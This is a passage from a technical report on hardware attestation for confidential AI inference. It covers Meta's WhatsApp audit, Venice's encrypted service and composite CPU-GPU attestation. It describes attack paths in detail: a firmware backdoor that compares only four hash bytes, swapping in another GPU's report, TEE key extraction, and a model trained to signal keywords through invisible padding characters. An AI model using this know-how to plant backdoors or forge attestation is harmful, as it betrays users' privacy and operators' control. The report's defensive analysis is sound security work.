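The audit also found that WhatsApp on the phone relied on the firmware's own report of its version. An AMD chip derives its report-signing key from a fused secret and the versions of its firmware. AMD's certificate for the key lists those versions, and the firmware also writes them into each report. WhatsApp compared the versions in the report with a minimum but did not check them against the certificate.

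An attacker who exploits a known flaw in a chip's old firmware can make it sign a report with a genuine VM's measurements and the latest version numbers. But the compromised firmware cannot derive the newer firmware's key, and the certificate for its own key still lists the old versions. After the fix, WhatsApp compares the version numbers in the report with those in the certificate and rejects the report if they differ.

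Similarly, if researchers found a flaw in a VM image and Meta replaced it, an insider could still start the old image, because its entry in the public log never expired. Entries for VM images now expire after three weeks. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn images and other files every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours.

The reports also contained no random value from the phone, so the phone could not check whether a report was new. An attacker who had once extracted a VM's connection keys could have kept presenting its old report indefinitely, from any computer. Meta then added a random value from each connection to the reports.

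By the last fix review in May 2025, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. The other eight were low severity or informational. Hess and colleagues did not examine physical attacks or AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, so the fixes are not evidence that the system resists physical attacks or that the firmware is sound.

Two of the partly resolved problems were high-severity. In one, the phone accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, although keys that researchers had extracted from compromised chips were available online. Meta now logs which chips it uses, but outsiders cannot confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips.

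The other was that outsiders could not rebuild the VM image from source, which limits what even a complete set of measurements can prove. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could exploit this. Suppose the engineer replaces the firmware, which should compare all 32 bytes of each expected hash, with a version that compares only the first four. This version behaves normally in tests, and Meta approves its launch digest and publishes the digest in the log. The engineer then needs a malicious initrd whose hash starts with the right four bytes. Finding one takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶. The hardware would measure the firmware correctly, and the phone would accept the VM.

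Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each program in the image came from. This makes it harder for one engineer to insert such a change, but outsiders still cannot rebuild the whole image and compare hashes.

### Attesting the weights

The verifier needs a separate hash of the weights, because the same inference server can load many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the server program contain no secrets, because anyone may inspect it, and that it load whatever model its owner supplies.

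Large models usually consist of several files, and it is easy to combine their hashes badly. Meta sorts a directory's files by name, hashes the contents of each, and hashes the results together. If c₁ to cₙ are the contents in that order, the digest is

W = H(H(c₁) ‖ H(c₂) ‖ … ‖ H(cₙ)).

W does not include the file names. An engineer could put an extra file next to the genuine weights, where reviewers might ignore it because nothing uses it. The engineer could later rename the files, keeping their alphabetical order, so that the server loads the extra file as the model while W stays the same. Hess and colleagues recommend hashing a package that preserves the names. Meta has not fixed this problem, arguing that its private files cannot run code in the VM.

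The system the auditors first saw loaded weights from Python's "pickle" files, which can contain programs as well as numbers, so a malicious model could have taken over the server. Meta then moved to vLLM and to safetensors, a format that holds only data.

Gloria Z points out that a check early in loading may miss later changes to the model. For example, a server may round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, or add a small adapter file that changes the model's behaviour. The hash then matches the file on disk, and the verifier has to learn from the server's code how the model was changed before it reached the GPU.

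A verifier also needs a reference value. Meta publishes the digests of its models and system prompts but keeps the contents private, so outsiders can detect when a model changes without learning what either version does. A digest would be more informative if an independent evaluator published the hash of the weights it had tested.

Private weights can also undermine a privacy claim. In a scenario from the audit, Meta engineers train a model to add many invisible characters to its response whenever a request contains certain keywords. Encryption hides the response but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell which requests contained the keywords. The server's code would be unchanged and its logging would still be off. Meta has not resolved this problem, which it considers hard to exploit and low in impact.

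### Access after start-up

Administrators can change a running VM if its software gives them access. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a container, even one running in a confidential VM. The administrator then has full access to the data, and the launch measurement does not change.

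Their remedy gives secrets to a particular program instead of to the whole VM. A module in the guest's kernel, which the launch evidence covers, hashes the running AI program and signs the result. A separate service releases decryption keys only if the hash is on an approved list. The team also disabled the kernel's functions for copying a program's memory. On an H200 GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model, this added no slowdown beyond that of the confidential VM. However, the module depends on the guest's kernel, so an administrator who found a flaw in that kernel could defeat the protection.

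Meta's production VMs accept no remote logins, and engineers diagnose problems through a program with a small, fixed set of commands. Once a VM has created its encryption keys, logs can leave it only if they match an approved pattern in the measured image. Before then, the VM can export logs freely, but it has not yet received any messages.

### Venice's encrypted inference

The service of Venice, a smaller provider, shows how much a valid attestation can leave out. Venice sells access to many AI models and offers end-to-end encryption for some of them. In 2026, Bednar spent a few days testing what the service's attestations covered, as he describes in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. He had already written a program that connects ordinary AI tools to the service.

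The user's computer encrypts each prompt with a key from an Intel TDX attestation. The prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a gateway, a confidential VM run by another company, Phala. The gateway decrypts it and forwards it to an attested router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU. The user sees only the gateway's attestation and relies on the gateway to check the next machine. Bednar confirmed that the gateway does this and ties the connection to the attested key.

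However, he found several gaps:

- The gateway builds its code at start-up, partly from files stored earlier, so its measurement does not identify the exact program that runs.
- Someone may be able to add a key for remote login with full privileges, and the attestation doesn't show whether anyone has.
- The measured settings allow public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose parts of failed requests.
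- The gateway records whether the next machine passed its check, but on Venice's route it doesn't stop if the check fails.
- The measured claims exclude the software that serves the model and the weights.

Because of the last gap, a user has no hardware evidence of which model answered or what program ran it. The logging gap is different because the measurements accurately identified settings that permitted logging. A user who checked only that the attestation was valid would have missed that logging was permitted.

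Bednar found no evidence that Venice or Phala read anyone's prompts, and he considers the attestations much better than an ordinary promise not to log. His findings come from one person's tests at one time. But he adds that Andrew Miller, who runs a dashboard that checks about twenty such providers daily, also concluded independently that Venice's attestation covers only parts of the path.

### Two designs that narrow the gap

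Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design serves three parties who don't trust one another: the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider. They first need to agree on the program that runs in the TEE. One party builds it and publishes the result, and the others build it from the same source code and compare hashes. This would expose the four-byte firmware if someone also read the source. If identical builds are impossible, the parties can use tools that compare the compiled program with its source, but this requires more judgement.

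The model's owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a TEE with an approved measurement. The TEE includes a temporary public key in its attestation, and the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key so that only that TEE can decrypt the reply. This gives the owner evidence about which program received the weights, but users still need an attested hash as evidence of which weights the program received.

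Attackers can also avoid the TEE by attacking the key service. Anyone who can edit its policy can grant themselves access to the weights, and a cloud provider that hosts the service may be able to bypass the policy. The owner can run the service on its own machines, or inside the TEE, but then has to build it securely. The policy also has to stop accepting versions of the program with known flaws, or an attacker could run one to obtain the key.

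The design offers three ways to include an accelerator:

| Arrangement | What the CPU side can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator has a TEE and holds the only decryption keys | Only encrypted data | Few accelerators support it |
| The CPU and the accelerator each have a TEE | Prompts and weights, inside the CPU's TEE | The verifier has to trust software in both |
| Only the CPU has a TEE, and hardware or the hypervisor reserves the accelerator for it | Prompts and weights, inside the CPU's TEE | Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted |

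If only the accelerator held the keys, the CPU's operating system would forward data it could not read, and protecting prompts and weights would not require attesting the operating system. NVIDIA's current GPUs need a TEE on both the CPU and the GPU because the driver, which runs on the CPU, holds the session keys.

The third arrangement suits accelerators with no TEE of their own. The CPU's TEE might be the only environment allowed to use the PCIe link, or the whole VM, including the attached accelerator, might be treated as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" and say it still needs isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable debugging. The verifier also gets no signed report from the accelerator, so it has no direct evidence of the accelerator's firmware. The paper sets out principles and risks but does not test an implementation.

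Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, relies more on publication. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, on servers with Apple chips and a reduced version of Apple's operating system. Apple promised to record the measurement of every production image in a public log that outsiders can check for altered entries, and to release the images for inspection within 90 days. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Apple also said the servers would have no remote login and would export only approved kinds of log message.

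A public log prevents Apple from secretly sending one user's request to a special image, because the user's device would reject an image that was not in the log, and researchers could examine one that was. Apple could still release a harmful image, and researchers may overlook a subtle backdoor because they mostly get compiled programs, with source code for only some components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reproducible builds would make the researchers' work easier.

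Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the operating system and runs the service. Its users therefore don't need to trust a separate cloud provider's paravisor, but they depend on one company for almost everything. Apple said that an outside observer would monitor its checks on the hardware. Meta spreads these roles across more companies, with AMD and NVIDIA certifying the chips and Cloudflare keeping the log. But the log is a simple list without the structure that would let outsiders detect altered entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare to maintain it honestly.

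### Evidence for common claims

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The VM runs a certain kernel version | A launch measurement, runtime register or virtual TPM that identifies the kernel and its command line, and a reference value from a build that others can reproduce | That the kernel has no serious flaw, and that nobody has changed it in memory since start-up |
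| The server is a certain build of vLLM | A hash of the container and its settings, which measured code checks before starting it, and evidence that nobody can add code or log in | That no malicious request has taken over the server, and which model it runs |
| The server runs a certain model | A hash of the weights, file names, adapters and prompts, taken from the copy that the server loads; code showing any later conversion; and a valid GPU report | How the model behaves, and whether other servers run a different model |
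| Logging is off | Measured settings and log filters, and a review of every route out of the VM, including error messages and diagnostic tools | That response lengths and timing reveal nothing, and that no gateway records prompts before they reach the VM |
| The server produced a certain number of tokens | Measured code that counts every token and reads the counter after receiving a fresh nonce, and evidence that no other program can request a signature | That nobody altered the count in memory, that the requests came from real customers, and that other servers produced nothing |

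## How can CPU and GPU evidence be joined without one vouching for the other?

A verifier can check each chip's signed report, but it also needs evidence that the confidential VM is using the GPU that produced the GPU report. The CPU's quote identifies the VM's software and the GPU's report identifies the GPU's firmware, but neither identifies what is at the other end of the PCIe link. Composite attestation, which appraises several attesters together, therefore has to establish both the state of each part and how the parts are connected.

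### Substituting a good report

Suppose a company will release the key to its model weights only if the VM's GPU runs approved firmware with debugging off. The operator has two GPUs. GPU A meets these conditions, but GPU B is in a debug mode that lets the operator read its memory. The operator attaches B to the VM, and the attack then takes four steps:

1. The company sends a nonce.
2. The VM's CPU signs a quote containing the nonce.
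3. The operator sends the same nonce to GPU A, which is in another server, and A signs a report.
4. The operator sends the company the quote and A's report.

Both signatures are genuine, both reports are fresh, and every measurement matches its reference value. The company releases the key, and the VM loads the weights into B.

In RFC 9711, Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues warn that if a part's attestation token travels beside the main token instead of inside it, an attacker can replace a faulty part's evidence with good evidence from another device.

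Well-designed software in the VM would run its own check on the GPU and refuse to send anything to B. But the company would then be relying on the VM's check, and A's report would add nothing.

### Three ways to combine the reports

In one arrangement, a program in the VM requests the GPU's report, checks it and puts "GPU passed" in the data that the CPU signs. The company never sees the GPU's signature, so it has to trust the program and the kernel beneath it. The security-level rule applies here, because the claim about a chip that keeps its keys in silicon comes from a VM running a general-purpose operating system. An attacker who takes over the VM could report that a GPU passed even if no GPU exists.

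The CPU's token can instead carry the GPU's own signed token. The program in the VM binds the report to the quote with a hash, as it would bind a model's response. If n is the nonce and R is the GPU's signed report, the program submits

d = H(n ‖ R)

for the CPU to sign and sends R alongside the quote. The company checks R against NVIDIA's certificates and d against the quote. Nobody can change R without invalidating the GPU's signature, or replace it after the CPU has signed d. The rule exempts nested tokens, and this arrangement deserves the same exemption because the GPU still signs its own claims.

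However, nesting prevents substitution only after the CPU signs. If the program accepts a report from the operator's side of the machine, the operator can give it A's report, and the CPU will sign that report's hash. The program therefore has to make sure it has the right report before the CPU signs.

In the last arrangement, the verifier receives the CPU and GPU reports separately, and both contain the same nonce. This shows that both chips signed after the verifier created the nonce, but the operator can forward a nonce to any GPU, so the match doesn't show that the VM is using that GPU. Deriving the GPU's nonce from the VM's public key wouldn't fix this, since the operator can forward that value too. The security-level rule doesn't apply, because neither chip signs anything for the other.

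| Arrangement | What the signatures bind together | Who must be trusted | Security-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CPU side signs a statement about the GPU | The statement and the VM's measurements | The VM's software, for both the GPU's state and the connection | Applies |
| The CPU's token carries the GPU's signed token | The GPU's exact report and the VM's measurements | The GPU for its own state; the VM's software for the connection | Exempts the GPU's claims |
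| The reports travel separately with a shared nonce | Each report and the nonce | Each chip for its own state; whoever collected the reports for the connection | Does not apply |

### Carrying a report and claiming a connection

A VM that carries a GPU's report does not vouch for its contents. Suppose an attacker takes over the VM and makes it present GPU A's report while using GPU B. The firmware hash and debug status in the report are still true of A. The false claim, that A is the GPU attached to this VM, comes from the VM.

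The VM can make this claim without breaking the security-level rule because it is reporting on its own connection, which it can observe, and not signing on the GPU's behalf. However strong the GPU's signature is, the claim is only as reliable as the VM's software.

The VM can check which GPU it is connected to by using the encrypted session that its driver sets up with the GPU. SPDM, the protocol for these sessions, requires the device to sign the key exchange. If the VM's software confirms that the same GPU signed both the key exchange and the report, then the GPU in the report also holds the session keys. This check doesn't show where the GPU is. An operator could still put a relay between the VM and a GPU in another building, but the relay would see only encrypted data.

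The cost argument for the security-level rule also applies to the combined evidence. Let G be the cost of forging the GPU's report, V the cost of making the VM's software misreport its connection, and C the cost of breaking the CPU's TEE. An attacker who wants a verifier to accept the wrong GPU needs only the cheapest of these:

F = min(G, V, C).

Using the invented prices from earlier, suppose it costs $1,000,000 to break the GPU root of trust, $100,000 to break the CPU TEE, and $5,000 to break the operating system that joins them. An attacker can then forge the claim that the two are connected for $5,000.

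Relying on the VM for evidence of its connection to the GPU adds little risk for a company protecting its weights, because an attacker who controls the VM can already steal them there, before the driver encrypts them, without faking a connection. The weakness matters more when the verifier wants to confirm the connection itself, for example to learn which GPUs a particular workload used.

### Binding a device with SPDM and TDISP

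Two standards allow the CPU's security firmware to help establish the connection, so that it does not depend entirely on the driver. SPDM authenticates the device and collects its measurements. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which runs inside SPDM messages, controls how a confidential VM takes over a PCIe device, or a part of one that the operator has assigned to it. The process is roughly as follows:

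1. A security manager on the CPU authenticates the device, opens a protected session and sets up encryption on the PCIe link.
2. The manager tells the device to lock the configuration of the part assigned to the VM.
3. The VM examines the device's certificates and measurements, along with an interface report that lists, among other things, the memory ranges the device exposes.
4. If the VM accepts the device, the manager starts it, and the CPU allows it to access the VM's private memory.

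The operator's hypervisor still chooses which device to offer. If the hypervisor later changes the locked configuration, the device leaves its running state and the protected connection stops working. Intel's TDX Connect puts the CPU's security manager in the TDX module, while AMD's SEV-TIO puts it in firmware on the chip's security processor. A flaw in the GPU driver alone can no longer make the CPU connect a different device. The VM still decides whether to accept the device, and a remote verifier learns about the connection only if the VM's evidence includes it.

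*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a format for that evidence. One attestation token can describe any number of devices, and it can stand alone or form part of a larger token for the whole platform. The entry for each device can contain up to 239 measurements, the device's certificates, its signed response to a challenge, and its TDISP interface report.

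The format also records the nonces, the messages that the device signed and the hash algorithm it used, so that a third party can check the device's signature. The device's claims are a plain list inside another issuer's token, but the signed measurements resemble a nested token because the platform cannot alter them without detection.

A device provides the interface report only after its configuration has been locked, so the report is the closest thing in the entry to evidence of a connection. But the proposed format includes no device signature over the report. The device still vouches for its own firmware, but a remote verifier has to trust the platform that put the report in the token for evidence of the connection.

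Poirier and colleagues' draft also allows entries for older PCIe devices that do not support SPDM, so that organisations can keep using existing hardware while they replace it. These entries contain identification data, such as manufacturer and model numbers. Because the data is unsigned, another device or a software imitation could present the same numbers. A verifier should not treat such an entry as evidence that a genuine GPU will protect the weights.

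The draft does not cover moving a running VM to another host, because SPDM does not currently address this. After such a move, the earlier evidence would describe devices that the VM no longer uses.

CPU support for this approach is further along than its use with GPUs. Poirier and colleagues list Arm CCA, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX as supporting device assignment. NVIDIA has advertised Blackwell as capable of trusted I/O, but the B200 tests still used staging buffers. A verifier therefore needs to know both the GPU's model and the mode it is using. TDISP covers only the PCIe connection, so it does not show that the NVLink connections between GPUs are protected.

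### Intel Trust Authority's composite token

Intel already offers composite attestation for TDX VMs and NVIDIA GPUs. Intel (2026), in *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority*, describes how the service works:

1. A client program in the VM collects a TDX quote and asks the GPU driver for evidence from up to eight GPUs.
2. The client sends both kinds of evidence to Intel Trust Authority.
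3. Intel Trust Authority checks the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. NVIDIA's service compares the evidence with its reference values and returns a signed result.
5. Intel Trust Authority checks the certificate on NVIDIA's result and includes the result in its own signed token.

NVIDIA receives the GPU's own signed report, so Intel does not vouch for the GPU at that stage. But in Intel's sample, the token that the relying party receives contains NVIDIA's findings as ordinary claims, with no NVIDIA signature to check. The relying party therefore trusts NVIDIA to have appraised the GPU and Intel to have copied the result correctly.

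The sample token also has no claim that the GPUs belong to the VM. Intel allows the GPU to be on a local or remote server, as long as the driver runs on the same server as the GPU, so a valid composite token does not show that the CPU and GPU share a machine. The sample does not show a nonce common to the VM and the GPUs either. Its two GPUs have the same 32-byte nonce, but the VM's data contains the placeholder "aaaaa".

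A relying party can still infer a connection if it recognises the VM's measurements and knows how the measured client works. The client would have to get the GPU evidence from the same driver that later sends work to the GPU, and confirm that the GPU in the report holds the session keys. The evidence for the connection would then come from the VM's software, which the composite token identifies.

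Intel also offers GPU attestation without the TDX quote, but warns that this is not a complete confidential computing solution. The combined service issues no token if NVIDIA's service fails, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel Trust Authority can use a local GPU verifier instead, which makes it less dependent on NVIDIA's availability but still requires trust in NVIDIA, which supplies the verifier's reference values and certificate status.

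### Dividing the work between verifiers

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchical pattern in which a lead verifier receives all the evidence, sends each part to a specialist and combines the results. Intel's service resembles this pattern, with Intel Trust Authority as the lead verifier and NVIDIA's service as the specialist.

Appraisal may be divided this way because a manufacturer does not want to share its reference values, or because no single organisation knows enough to appraise every chip in a changing data centre. However, the division means that a compromised lead verifier can approve a bad machine or combine the results incorrectly. Deshpande and colleagues therefore require specialists to sign their results and the lead verifier to check those signatures. If a component has not signed its own evidence, the lead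 verifier must sign it before passing it on, which adds another party to trust, but a GPU avoids this by signing its own report.

The draft's alternative is a chain of verifiers. Each verifier appraises the parts it understands and passes the evidence and results so far to the next. The relying party may contact any verifier in the chain and has to trust all of them. Any verifier could drop evidence or insert a false result, so the draft recommends that each one sign its own results and that later recipients be able to check them.

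Neither pattern solves the substitution problem by itself. NVIDIA's service can confirm that A is a genuine GPU with approved firmware, but A's report does not identify the VM. The TDX quote can also be valid without identifying the GPU. At least one verifier has to receive both sets of evidence and specifically test whether they are connected. In the hierarchical pattern, the lead verifier would naturally do this, but Deshpande and colleagues leave the overall verdict to its policy and do not define such a test.

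### Testing an overall status

A relying party might prefer one answer for the whole machine. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a token format that provides one for Azure VMs with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. The token has separate parts for the results of the TDX platform, the VM's software and each GPU. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, so it is not an IETF standard, and its third version came out in July 2026.

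The May version takes an all-or-nothing approach, in which the relying party releases secrets only if every component is trusted and all of them are bound together. It has one field for the overall status and an optional one for whether the parts are "provably bound to each other". Kostal and colleagues note a current preference for setting the overall status to the lowest status of any component.

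*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2025) defines the possible statuses. "Affirming" means the verifier supports the claim, "warning" means it has found a concern, and "contraindicated" means it considers the component untrustworthy in that respect. "None" means the verifier reached no conclusion. Hardware is rated "affirming" if it has passed checks as genuine and supported, and gets a "warning" if it is genuine but has known security vulnerabilities.

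Suppose a VM uses two GPUs, each holding half the weights, and the GPUs exchange data through the VM. GPU 1 has old firmware with a published vulnerability, and everything else is current. GPU 1 gets a "warning", so the machine gets one too, even though the other components are "affirming". This is the right result for a company protecting its weights, because an attacker who exploits GPU 1 could take half the weights and read the intermediate results of users' requests. The other GPU's current firmware would not prevent that.

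The results for individual components are still useful because they show which GPU needs attention. In a similar case in Intel's documentation, one GPU passes and another has measurements and versions that do not match. The overall GPU result is false, and Intel suggests the relying party can use the details to decide whether to quarantine a GPU.

Other cases show what the lowest-status rule leaves out:

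| Case | CPU | VM software | GPU | Lowest status | What the relying party also needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware is outdated | Affirming | Affirming | Warning | Warning | Whether any secret data reaches this GPU |
| CPU firmware is outdated | Warning | Affirming | Affirming | Warning | Whether the flaw could falsify the VM's evidence |
| GPU report comes from another machine | Affirming | Affirming | Affirming | Affirming | Whether the GPU is bound to the VM |
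| The verifier cannot appraise the GPU | Affirming | Affirming | None | Depends on where "none" ranks | Why the verifier reached no conclusion |

In the first case, the rule may be too strict. If the VM never sends secrets to the outdated GPU, the company might reasonably go ahead. Kostal and colleagues deliberately leave such differences in data flow out of the format, which keeps it simple but can cause unnecessary refusals.

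An outdated CPU can be more serious than an outdated GPU, although both produce a "warning". The evidence about the VM's software and the VM's claim about its connection both depend on the CPU. If a CPU flaw lets an attacker forge quotes, the "affirming" status of the VM's software means little. A company that rejects all warnings doesn't need to distinguish the two cases, but one that accepts some should consider which component caused the warning.

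The substituted report gets the best possible overall status because every component the verifier examined was sound. The relying party therefore has to require a separate positive result for the connection, and treat "unknown" or a missing result as a failure.

The numbers behind the statuses could also cause a programming error. Voit and colleagues assign 0 to "none", 2 to "affirming", 32 to "warning" and 96 to "contraindicated". A program that takes the smallest number would therefore choose "affirming" over "warning". Taking the largest would avoid this, but it would choose "affirming" over "none" and so hide a component that the verifier could not appraise. For an all-or-nothing decision, the program should check that every component is "affirming".

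Each component's status also has to be correct before anyone combines the statuses. In the May draft's sample token, the TDX platform is "OutOfDate" and has two security advisories, but its hardware and overall status are both "affirming". If those advisories describe vulnerabilities that affect this platform, the definitions by Voit and colleagues call for a "warning". A verifier might have a reason to disregard the advisories, such as that they concern a feature the VM does not use, but the sample includes no such reason.

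The sample's GPU is also "affirming", although the verifier found no matching reference values for its fuses and some of its firmware. The sample identifies the same GPU as a Blackwell chip in one place and a Hopper chip in another, so it is probably an illustration assembled by hand. That means it isn't evidence of how a working verifier behaves. But Intel also shows an "OutOfDate" TDX platform, with six advisories, next to a successful GPU result. The "overall" result in that token covers only the GPUs, so a relying party that checked nothing else would miss the CPU's status.

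The field for whether the parts are bound has a similar weakness, because the May draft does not specify what counts as proof. One verifier might require TDISP evidence while another accepts a shared nonce, so a relying party needs to know which test its verifier used. The draft does include one claim, for the purpose of the GPU's evidence, that can help guard against substitution. A GPU can produce evidence for a VM or, through a separate route, for the operator's infrastructure checks, and the claim lets a relying party reject evidence produced for the wrong purpose. The claim can also distinguish a GPU using TDISP from one using staging buffers, as the GPU in the sample does.

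Even a correct result describes only the moment when the verifier's evidence was collected. Kostal and colleagues assume that the VM keeps the same hardware throughout its life, so the platform must block any attempt to add a GPU while the VM is running. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. This second assumption excludes a common way of running models too large for one GPU, even on Blackwell servers that encrypt NVLink traffic.

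## Where does the security-level rule fail?

The security-level rule assumes that, of any two modules, one is at least as secure as the other. It also assumes that a single module does the signing and that the verifier cannot check the claim in any other way. Each assumption fails somewhere in AI servers. Some of the apparent exceptions are true counterexamples, while others fall outside the rule's scope or show that someone misjudged a module's level.

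### Modules without a single ranking

An attacker with physical access to the server would find the CPU an easier target than the GPU, because a confidential VM's data is in memory modules on the circuit board, whereas an H100's memory is inside the chip's package. A remote attacker has to look for flaws in firmware and software, where the GPU may be the easier target. NVIDIA's engineers wrote in ACM Queue that they requested the H100's confidential computing features late in the chip's hardware development. This gives a verifier no reason to assume that the GPU is stronger against every attacker, though it doesn't show that the GPU has flaws.

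*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attacker with physical access could extract attestation keys from current Intel server CPUs and use them to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the work outside any TEE. The GPU's keys remained secret, but the attacker could take a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and use forged CPU evidence to make that GPU appear to be part of the attacker's machine.

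The earlier calculations used a cost of $100,000 to break a CPU TEE and $1,000,000 to break a GPU's root of trust, without specifying the attacker. The table below gives separate costs for two attackers. The $1,000 figure is Chuang and colleagues' upper estimate for their attack, and the other figures are invented.

| Module | Cost to a remote attacker | Cost to an attacker with the server on a workbench |
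|---|---|---|
| CPU TEE with external memory | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| GPU with memory in its package | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |

Having one chip sign for another can make a claim cheaper to forge, even if nobody can tamper with the link between them. Suppose the CPU's security firmware collects the GPU's firmware hash and signs it. A remote attacker can forge this claim for $60,000, the same as without the CPU's signature, but the cost for an attacker with physical access falls from $1,000,000 to $1,000. If the GPU signs for the CPU instead, the physical attacker's cost stays at $1,000, but the remote attacker's cost falls from $100,000 to $60,000.

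If cᵢ(A) is what attacker i has to spend to break module A, then A is at least as secure as B only if

cᵢ(A) ≥ cᵢ(B) for every attacker i.

Neither chip meets this condition, so security levels form a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked. The rule in its original form therefore fails, because a verifier who gives each module one number will permit at least one of the two damaging signatures.

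Draft 10 defines four security levels. Level 4 requires defences against someone who has captured the device, but its definition does not repeat level 3's criteria for resisting remote attacks. A chip with strong physical defences and weak network defences could therefore claim level 4, which would hide the weakness. Mandyam and colleagues fixed the set of levels so that every recipient would understand them, and suggested that manufacturers who found them inadequate could add a more detailed claim of their own.

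The levels also combine several properties. A signing key in a TPM may be very hard to copy but much easier to misuse, as Thomas and colleagues found with their email filter. Even TEEs with the same label can protect different things. Christer and Rezabek (2024) reviewed Intel's and AMD's designs and noted that each manufacturer has its own isolation guarantees and measurements.

### The manufacturers' replies

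AMD and Intel replied to the research in October 2025. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it planned no mitigations. The team had also attacked AMD's chips, but the keys it extracted there were signing keys from software inside a confidential VM, not AMD's attestation keys. Intel maintained in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot fix the weakness in current CPUs.

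These replies are consistent with putting CPU TEEs at level 3, which does not require physical defences. Anyone who relied on a CPU TEE to resist an attacker with physical access and tools had misjudged its level.

NVIDIA had set a different boundary two months earlier. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against basic physical attacks, including taps on the PCIe link and on server memory, as a goal and excludes only sophisticated ones. But it leaves protecting the VM's memory to the CPU manufacturers, who exclude physical attacks on it. A customer who read only NVIDIA's document could therefore expect more protection than the CPU manufacturers promise.

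Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users have since begun to check where their hardware is. One method lets users confirm that a TEE is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter method accepts only specific CPUs that users know are in secure places. Both methods limit who can get physical access, but neither makes the CPU itself harder to attack.

### Weak components that start strong ones

A hypervisor creates each confidential VM and loads its first software, even though the VM is meant to be protected from the hypervisor. If loading software counted as vouching for it, every rented confidential VM would break the security-level rule.

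The security-level rule does not apply to software that only loads code for the hardware to measure. A malicious hypervisor can load different software into a VM on an AMD server, but the security processor will then sign a different hash. The hypervisor controls how the code reaches the hardware, but it does not produce or sign the claim about that code.

The same reasoning applies to a driver that delivers firmware to a GPU. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. The reasoning also applies to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that technicians use to control a server remotely. The controller can switch the machine off, but NVIDIA's GPUs block its routes to customers' data.

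A bootloader that measures the kernel is different. The verifier relies on the bootloader's measurement, so the rule applies.

Loading is harder to separate from vouching when the weak component also helps to start the hardware protections. In 2026, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware) described an attack in which a malicious cloud host used its control of start-up to read and change the memory of SEV-SNP VMs and forge attestation reports. The attack needed no physical access and succeeded every time.

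AMD had acknowledged a related problem in October 2025. A malicious hypervisor could interfere with SEV-SNP while it was initialising and possibly undermine the integrity of a VM's memory, according to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, which repeats AMD's notice. AMD has released mitigations. The check on what the hardware loads can also fail. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors validated signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the CPU. The flaw let attackers load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

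In these cases, the TEE's level was lower than it appeared, because the TEE depended on something weaker. Let c(x) be the cost of attacking component x directly. Its effective cost is

E(x) = min(c(x), E(y) for every y on which x depends).

Suppose a CPU TEE costs $100,000 to attack directly, but a malicious hypervisor can change how the TEE's protections start. The operator already controls the hypervisor, so its E is close to $0. An outsider would first have to break into the hypervisor, so their E might be $20,000. A verifier who used $100,000 as the TEE's level would be misapplying the rule, though the rule has not failed here.

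A verifier can test for this kind of dependence by assuming that the loader is malicious. The verifier has to count the loader as part of the measurer unless every change the loader can make to the machine's state produces a different measurement or stops the machine from starting.

### Several weak witnesses

Suppose a verifier wants to know how much data left a server in a day, because a large transfer might contain stolen weights. A network card, a switch and a separate monitoring device each count the traffic and sign their own totals. An attacker can corrupt any one of them for $40,000. A stronger module that could do the same job would cost $100,000 to corrupt.

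If the verifier accepts a total only when all three weak devices report it, the attacker has to corrupt all three, which costs $120,000 and is harder than corrupting the strong one. If the verifier accepts any total that two devices report, the system tolerates one broken device, but the attack costs only $80,000.

None of this breaks the rule, because each device signs only its own count. But suppose the strong module produces the count and the three devices jointly sign it, using a scheme that needs all three keys. The rule would forbid this because each device is weaker than the module. Yet forging the joint signature costs $120,000, while corrupting the module costs $100,000, so the joint signature doesn't reduce protection. This is a counterexample to the rule, provided that the link carrying the count to each device is at least as hard to attack as the module. The rule should compare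 the cost of corrupting the source with the cost of corrupting the cheapest set of components that can produce an acceptable signature.

The three devices can lose their advantage over the strong module if they share a flaw. If they run the same operating system and one $50,000 exploit works on all of them, the cost of forgery falls from $120,000 to $50,000, which is half the cost of attacking the strong module.

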